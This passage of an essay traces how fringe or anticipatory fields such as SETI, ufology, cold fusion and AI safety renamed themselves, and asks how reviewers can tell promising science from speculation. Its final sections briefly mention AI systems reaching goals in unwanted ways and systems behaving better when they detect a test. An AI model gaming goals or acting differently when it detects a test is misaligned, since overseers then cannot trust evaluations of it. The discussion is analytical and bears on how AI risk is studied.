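The old name had embarrassed Congress, but it evidently did not put off private donors. The SETI Institute, a private organization founded in 1984, took over the search of individual stars and raised $7.5 million to run it until mid-1995. The donors included William Hewlett and David Packard, the founders of Hewlett-Packard.

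### Technosignatures

In 2007 Jill Tarter introduced the word "technosignature", by analogy with "biosignature", a sign of life. It covers lasers, industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere and waste heat from enormous structures, as well as radio signals. The new term partly reflected a wider scope for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and it also made the search sound like a branch of astrobiology.

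In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, Tarter says that a senior NASA official changed the agency's call for proposals to admit technosignatures. At about the same time, she says, Representative Lamar Smith helped remove a ban on SETI that the National Science Foundation had put in its own call in 1993. NASA previously had no SETI programmes and did not ask for proposals, according to Scientific American's opinion piece *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*.

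NASA has changed its language too. In 2003 a history page on its website said that the agency was still very interested in astrobiology. The current version says "astrobiology and technosignatures". *NASA Inspector General Audit of the SETI Institute* (2019) says the institute was established in 1984 to research technosignatures, more than twenty years before Tarter introduced the word.

The new name probably helped, but astronomers had also found thousands of planets around other stars since 1995. These discoveries gave researchers known places to look for signs of technology, which would have improved SETI's case under any name.

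### Eight changes compared

| Old name | New name | Who changed it | Stated reason | Did methods or membership change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETI | High Resolution Microwave Survey | NASA, under pressure from Congress | A broader context | Slightly | Cancelled within a year |
| SETI | Technosignatures | Tarter, then NASA | To include more than radio signals | Yes, more kinds of evidence | Some federal grants |
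| UFO | UAP | US defence officials | To cover more than flying objects, with less stigma | Partly, with new reporting systems | Official standing, but no better evidence of aliens |
| Exobiology | Astrobiology | NASA | To include the origin and future of life on Earth | Yes, many new members | An established field |
| Futurology | Foresight | Practitioners and governments | To prepare for several futures instead of predicting one | Partly; Delphi and scenarios survived | Government units, some since closed |
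| Anti-ageing medicine | Geroscience | Biologists of ageing | Ageing contributes to many diseases | Yes, these are different people | Mainstream funding |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Atomically precise manufacturing | Drexler and his allies | "Nanotechnology" had come to mean other things | Partly, with more laboratory work | Small government programmes, but no assembler |
| Cold fusion | Low-energy nuclear reactions | Researchers who carried on after 1989 | The process might not be fusion | Not much | Occasional grants, but no accepted demonstration |

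Astrobiology is the clearest success. In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson mocked exobiology as a science that had yet to show its subject matter existed. When NASA adopted the broader name "astrobiology" in the 1990s, it also brought in people who study microbes in hot springs, the early Earth and the chemistry of meteorites. Most astrobiologists therefore have something to observe, even though nobody has found life elsewhere. NASA's Astrobiology Institute, set up in 1998, grew to more than 700 scientists and faculty at 15 sites. But the supposed Martian fossils of 1996 had just made the subject famous, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the broader scope, and the new name itself may have contributed very little.

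Biologists adopted the name "geroscience" because they wanted a word that anti-ageing clinics had not already used, and it helped them keep rivals out of their field. It is not really a new name for anti-ageing medicine, because the people who sold hormones and supplements didn't become geroscientists, and many still use the term "anti-ageing medicine".

The change from UFO to UAP shows how quickly a neutral term can lose its neutrality. In 1952 Edward Ruppelt, head of Project Blue Book, introduced "unidentified flying object" as a more neutral term than "flying saucer", but the public soon took it to mean an alien spacecraft. "UAP" gained wide use after the Pentagon set up a task force in 2020, and officials then changed the A from "aerial" to "anomalous" to also cover objects in space and under water. Journalists now routinely explain that UAP is the new term for UFOs, which weakens the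 separation between the two terms.

Cold fusion got its bad reputation in 1989, when two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature, and most laboratories failed to reproduce it. Most researchers who kept working on it prefer the name "low-energy nuclear reactions". Their main conference now has "condensed matter nuclear science" in its title but keeps the initials ICCF, for International Conference on Cold Fusion. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of the effect, and put "cold fusion" in the title of its paper. Careful experimenters could evidently publish in a leading journal under the old name, though a positive result would surely have been harder to publish.

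### Friendly AI, safety, alignment and security

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. It had just sold its annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. The new name also sounded much less like science fiction. The institute turned from publicity towards mathematical research at about the same time, so the name described a real change. Even so, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, it also published strong reservations about the institute's technical work.

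Yudkowsky had called the institute's goal "friendly AI", which suggested a machine with a pleasant manner. By the mid-2010s researchers more often spoke of "alignment", meaning that an AI system's goals match what people want, or of "AI safety". A founding research director of Britain's AI institute, writing in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, thinks researchers adopted "AI safety" in about 2015 to make work on extinction more legitimate by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing.

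He thinks this partly worked, but it made the term less precise. People who cared mainly about extinction popularised "existential safety" to recover the meaning that "safety" had lost. His fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. More recently, somebody told him that they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This suggests that neither "safety" nor "alignment" is respectable in itself, and that researchers use whichever word currently separates them from people they find embarrassing.

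In 2025 the pressure to change names came from politicians. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”*, the Trump administration and technology interests had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness". Politicians lumped safety and ethics researchers together, though the researchers had spent years explaining that they were different groups.

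The British institute dropped one subject when it changed its name, but it kept its initials and most of its work. That July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The new name seems to have worked without much change in practice. A government that disliked the word "safety" would have found "security" easier to accept, and the research on dangerous AI continued.

### Does practice have to change too?

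The table seems to support the idea that a new name works only when practice changes with it. Astrobiology and geroscience brought in new people and methods and did well, while the microwave survey and low-energy nuclear reactions changed little and did badly. But with only two successes and two failures, a perfect match between changed practice and success would occur by chance one time in six.

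Knowing how a renamed field turned out can bias judgments of how much it changed, making a successful field's changes seem deep and a failed field's seem cosmetic. If NASA's survey had lasted ten years, its wider list of stars and its help for radio astronomers might now count as a change of practice. Success can also come before the changes, since NASA's money allowed astrobiology to recruit so many scientists. A list of famous renamings also leaves out fields that changed their names and disappeared, and those that became respectable without changing their names.

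A new name can change how people respond to something without changing the thing itself. In the 1980s hospitals dropped the word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging because it worried patients, but the machines, now called MRI, worked as before. In 2005 Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Raghavendra Rau found that investment funds which took the name of a fashionable investment style attracted about 28 per cent more money over the next year than would otherwise be expected. The increase was similar whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name.

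Experiments also show that labels affect some people more than others. In a survey published in 2011, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked some Americans whether "global warming" was happening and others whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44 per cent accepted global warming and 60 per cent accepted climate change, while about 87 per cent of Democrats accepted either one. The phrases differ slightly in meaning, since a cold winter seems to contradict "global warming" more than "climate change", but that cannot easily explain why only Republicans responded to the difference.

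More plausibly, a name can influence people who won't examine the work itself, such as a nervous patient or a busy investor. It has much less effect on someone who, like Bryan, already knows what the work is and wants to stop it. Reviewers of grant proposals probably fall somewhere in between, because they read the proposal but may begin with a prejudice. Researchers could test this by sending reviewers the same proposal with "SETI" in one version and "technosignatures" in the other.

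## Tests for telling anticipatory science from speculation

A new name may get a grant proposal a fairer reading, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the work deserves funding. Philosophers since Popper and Laudan have not agreed on a rule for separating science from pseudoscience, but several people have suggested more modest tests, which we can try on the fields described so far.

### Three questions from a space physicist

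In *Why SETI Is Science and UFOlogy Is Not*, the space physicist Mark Moldwin (2004) distinguishes science from pseudoscience by how researchers deal with other scientists. He asks whether they let colleagues scrutinise and criticise their work, whether they publish in peer-reviewed journals, and whether any advance in their field has reached the textbooks. He rejects the usual classroom test, whether researchers follow the scientific method, because ufologists may also discuss their sources of error and look for observations that others can confirm.

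SETI did well on these tests. Moldwin found more than 600 refereed articles on it, and NASA's Astrobiology Institute had admitted the SETI Institute in 2003 after a rigorous review. Ufologists did not belong to a scientific community, and most claimed to already have evidence of alien visits instead of looking for it. Moldwin accepted that this classification could change, since ufology would join mainstream science at once if an alien craft landed.

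These questions are easy to answer, but they partly measure whether scientists already accept a field, and a reviewer wants help deciding whether they should. SETI would have failed the textbook question in 1960. The question about criticism is the best of the three, because even an outsider can publish data and answer objections.

Moldwin also argued that SETI's methods produce useful science even if there are no aliens, whereas ufology produces nothing unless there is a spacecraft. The physicist Freeman Dyson similarly held that searches should be planned to produce useful science even if they find nothing. He thought NASA had broken this rule with the Viking missions, which it advertised as a definitive test for life on Mars. They found none, and by his account this set back the exploration of Mars by twenty years. But Wright (2021) concedes in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for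 Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that most radio SETI data probably have little other use in astronomy. SETI researchers therefore need to learn something from the absence of signals.

### What a thousand silent stars show

Some sceptics say that SETI isn't science, because no failed search can refute its main claim. The NESS's *SETI Science* (2008), a blog post by a supporter of the search, calls this a misuse of falsifiability. Wright's practical answer is to use each failed search to set an upper limit on how common signals could be without the search having found one.

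Suppose that astronomers search 1,000 comparable stars and find no signal of a kind they could detect. If a share p of such stars send one, the chance that a given star doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that all 1,000 don't is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To get the 95 per cent upper limit, we find the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The limit is therefore about 3 in 1,000, and for any large number n of stars it is about 3/n. If more stars than that were sending such signals, a search like this would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The result depends on three assumptions:

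- The 1,000 stars are a fair sample of the stars that the limit describes.
- Whether one star has a transmitter tells us nothing about the others.
- The search would have caught every signal of the chosen kind. If it would have caught only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 1,000. If each transmitter is on for a random 1 per cent of the time, it rises to about 30 per cent.

Astronomers can check part of the third assumption by adding artificial signals to their data and counting how many the software finds. The second assumption is harder to check. In *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2020) consider how a search's results should change our beliefs if life occurs in clusters, as it might if it spread by panspermia. In an extreme case, the 1,000 stars might form ten groups of 100, with transmitters at every star in a group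 or at none. The astronomers would then effectively have made only ten independent observations, and the limit would be about 26 per cent.

Even the original limit is weak, since it allows for 300 million transmitters in a galaxy of 100 billion comparable stars. Wright thinks researchers should publish such limits anyway, and gives the example of Raymond Davis, who reported a very weak limit on neutrinos in 1955. A referee compared him to a man who stands on a mountain, reaches for the moon, and concludes that it is more than eight feet away. Davis kept improving his experiments and eventually won a Nobel Prize. Physicists looking for dark matter work similarly, lowering their limits with each new instrument.

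### Why a file of sightings gives no limit

Project Blue Book left 701 of its more than 12,000 cases unexplained. These figures cannot be used to calculate how common alien craft could be, because the cases are reports, not a sample of the sky. Nobody knows how many hours people spent looking up, how likely they were to notice a craft, or how many saw something and did not report it. Without those numbers, nobody could put an upper limit on the number of unreported craft, even if investigators had explained every case.

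The 701 cases are not detections either. According to a book review in Skeptic, Allan Hendry, who investigated reports for Hynek's UFO centre, found in 1979 that witnesses in many supposedly conclusive cases had mistaken ordinary objects for flying saucers. Hoaxers also fooled dedicated UFO watchers at Warminster in England in 1970. The number of unexplained cases depends on how good the data were and how hard the investigators worked, and it includes anything they failed to recognise. Wright sees a similar difficulty in astronomical searches for anything odd, because the searchers struggle to say exactly what they did not find.

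Ufologists could set a limit by using instruments instead of witnesses. If cameras that would record any object above a certain size watched one area for 10,000 hours and recorded nothing unexplained, then unexplained objects above that size would appear there less than about three times per 10,000 hours on average, at the same 95 per cent level. Avi Loeb's observatories could in principle produce such a limit.

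### New predictions

Upper limits help a field that searches for something, but not one that tries to build something. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a more general test, which judges whole research programmes, meaning a set of central ideas and the changing theories that people build around them. A programme is progressive if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it after each surprise. Lakatos considered Newton's programme progressive because astronomers used it to predict the return of Halley's comet. He considered Marxism degenerating because its supporters had expected revolution first in the most industrial countries and explained afterwards why it had come in Russia.

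Ufology does badly on this test because it has predicted almost nothing in nearly eighty years. Velikovsky does better than he should, unless we also count his failed predictions. A new programme has no record to judge, and Lakatos admitted that a degenerating one can recover. The result also depends on when we start counting. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, points out that physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, which looks like stagnation, but that particle physics looks very successful if we count from early in the twentieth century.

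### Worth pursuing before it is worth believing

In 1977, Laudan, who later called the demarcation problem a pseudo-problem, drew a more useful distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as true, but they pursue one when they think it deserves work. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) observes that if scientists used the same standard for both, they would work only on the best-established theories. Paul Feyerabend complained about critics who want a guarantee before the research starts, since only the research can provide one.

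Fischer gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. At first, most evidence pointed to excess acid as the cause, so doctors had good reason not to accept the theory, but it was well worth testing. Similarly, long before most geologists believed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, it could explain with one idea why the coastlines and fossils of separate continents matched.

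It is harder to say what makes an idea worth pursuing. Laudan suggested looking at how fast its supporters were solving problems, but Fischer objects that the first few people can't use this test to decide whether to start. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) follow the American philosopher Charles Peirce and treat the choice as an investment. Researchers should weigh what they might learn, and how likely they are to learn it, against the resources required. With the best investments, they learn something whatever the result. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

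Anyone can justify a very unlikely idea by promising an enormous reward, so it helps to ask what the next piece of work would teach us rather than how important the final discovery would be. Contact with aliens would be equally important whether ufologists or astronomers made it, but another hundred UFO anecdotes would teach us very little.

### Two kinds of mistake

Any test will sometimes admit a worthless proposal and sometimes exclude a valuable one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are valuable. A lenient test that passes 90% of the valuable proposals and 10% of the others will admit 9 good ones and 99 bad ones. A strict test that passes 50% of the valuable proposals and 1% of the others will admit 5 good ones and about 10 bad ones. The strict test loses 4 more good proposals but excludes about 89 more bad ones, so it is better unless losing a good proposal does more harm than funding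 about 22 bad ones.

Funding a worthless programme and excluding a valuable one harm different people. A worthless programme harms the taxpayers and donors who fund it, respectable researchers in neighbouring fields, and patients if it sells treatments. The reviewers may also have to justify their decision to a senator. When reviewers exclude a valuable programme, its researchers lose their careers and everyone else loses the results, usually without knowing it. While doctors doubted Marshall and Warren's claim that a bacterium causes ulcers, many patients went on taking drugs to reduce acid when a course of antibiotics might have cured them. Because reviewers get blamed mainly for what they fund, they have a reason to be stricter than the public interest requires.

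There is still a good case for strictness, because credibility is scarce. Wright imagines asking an expert on planetary images to help look for alien artefacts on the Moon or Mars. The expert might fear having to co-author another paper on the "Face on Mars", a hill that looked like a face in early photographs. A field that repeatedly raises false alarms loses the colleagues who could have caught them. The NESS's *Unidentified Flying Objections* argues that most ufologists deserve to be called pseudoscientists because they take "unidentified" to mean "alien" and blame conspiracies for the lack of evidence.

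The argument against strict tests is that ridicule can keep people from collecting the data critics demand. NASA's panel made this point about pilots who don't report UAP. Scientists who fear for their careers may not build the instruments either. The evidence then stays poor, and critics can cite it to justify more ridicule.

### Wendt and Duvall's argument

In *Sovereignty and the UFO*, the political scientists Wendt and Duvall (2008) took this much further. They claimed that nobody has ruled out that some UFOs are alien spacecraft, though they did not claim that any are. They thought each of the usual arguments against alien visits was open to dispute, namely that the distances are too great, that visitors would have introduced themselves, and that governments would have noticed. They argued that rejecting the alien hypothesis therefore risked rejecting something true, and that it would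 be rational to investigate even a remote possibility because the discovery would be among the most important in history. They found it puzzling that no government had done so systematically.

"Sovereignty and the UFO," by Alexander Wendt and Raymond Duvall, argues that the taboo on taking UFOs seriously comes from the nature of the modern state. On this view, the state can command its citizens' loyalty because everyone assumes that only humans rule. A visitor with much better technology might be a rival ruler, so a state that took the possibility of such visitors seriously would cast doubt on its own authority. Officials are therefore not hiding the truth about UFOs, because they cannot ask whether any are extraterrestrial and the taboo saves them from having to.

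The political scientist Henry Farrell replied in a blog post, now on Good Authority, that Wendt and Duvall had shown no evidence that fears about sovereignty caused the neglect. Governments also ignore astrology, healing prayer and a published study claiming that Transcendental Meditation reduced fighting in Lebanon, even though none of these threatens human rule. His best objection was that the American government had paid for SETI, whose success would also prove that humans are not alone.

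Duvall and Wendt (2008) conceded that their explanation was unproven. They argued that SETI's aliens would be safely far away, and that prayer and astrology, unlike UFOs, leave no radar tracks. They were referring to a night in 1990 when two Belgian F-16s locked their radar on to an object over Brussels three times, though the pilots never saw it.

The reply about distance is fair, but later events count against the theory. The United States has since set up a Pentagon office, a NASA panel and a White House council to ask what UAP are, with no visible damage to its sovereignty. A simpler explanation for the earlier neglect is that officials didn't expect to find anything and didn't want to look foolish. Wendt and Duvall's argument from the stakes is also too broad, since it would justify investigating almost anything that would matter if true. Their practical advice was better. They said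 that studying individual cases afterwards was not enough and that researchers should also make systematic observations. NASA's panel recommended much the same fifteen years later, and a government can fund such observations without believing in alien visitors.

### The tests applied

The table applies four of these tests to the fields in the earlier sections. A question mark means that a well-informed person could reasonably disagree with the entry.

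| Field | Do researchers answer outside criticism? | Can a failure set a limit? | Have new predictions succeeded? | Is there a useful next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETI | Yes | Yes | Not yet (?) | Yes, wider searches |
| Ufology | Seldom (?) | Not from sighting files | No | Yes, better instruments (?) |
| Panspermia: microbes inside rocks | Yes | Yes, for each step of the journey | Partly | Yes |
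| Panspermia: diseases and octopuses from space | They reply but seldom give way | Rarely | One, organic dust (?) | No (?) |
| Molecular manufacturing | Yes (?) | Only for particular designs | Partly (?) | Yes, laboratory tests of single reactions |
| SENS | Yes (?) | Yes, for single repairs in mice | One repair lengthened mouse lives | Yes, for separate repairs |
| Cryonics | Partly (?) | Not for revival | No (?) | Yes, tests of preserved brains |
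| Foresight | Partly | No, but scoring does a similar job | Some, with many failures | Yes, dated forecasts |
| AI safety | Partly (?) | Only for the systems and conditions tested | Yes, in part (?) | Yes |

Some of the question marks need explaining. Moldwin counted the discovery of planets around other stars as a success for SETI, but most astronomers expected such planets whether or not they expected aliens. Drexler and de Grey answered their critics at length, but neither could offer the experiment the critics wanted. AI safety researchers predicted that AI systems would find unwanted ways to reach their goals, and some systems have, but the researchers seldom specified when or how often this would happen.

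Almost every entry in the last column is "yes." This test helps funders choose experiments, because they can pay for a study of preserved brains without endorsing cryonics. But it is nearly useless for excluding fields, since most contain something worth checking, even when their main claims are doubtful.

### Dangers that nobody can wait to observe

All these tests depend on researchers being able to wait for the evidence. SETI astronomers can wait, because a signal they miss this year may still be there next year. People who warn of a catastrophe can't wait for it to happen to find out whether they were right. Asteroid researchers could at least point to craters from earlier impacts, but people who warn about superintelligent machines have no record of earlier disasters to point to.

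Upper limits also work badly for AI safety. If a system behaves well in 1,000 tests, the same calculation gives a limit of at most about 3 misbehaviors in 1,000 similar tasks. At that rate, a system that does a million tasks a day could still misbehave 3,000 times a day. The limit also would not apply to the next system, which will be more capable. If a system behaves better when it detects a test, no number of tests it can detect would give a reliable limit.

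Fischer discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jamie Shaw to separate "urgent" science, which has a deadline set by a practical need, from "luxury" science, which has none. Shaw cites evidence that reviewers can predict a project's success to some degree over less than five years but not over longer periods, so he thinks they can choose sensibly only among urgent projects. The distinction does not help much with AI safety, because the two sides disagree about whether there is a deadline.

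Successful precautions would also be hard to recognise, because a prevented disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen, and both sides can claim to have been right. Researchers can reduce this problem by predicting smaller failures that should come first, and by saying in advance which results would make them less worried. If several generations of increasingly capable systems passed tests that sceptics had helped to design, and also behaved well in ordinary use, that should count against the warnings. It would not rule out a danger that appears only in much more capable systems, so people would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk they cannot measure.
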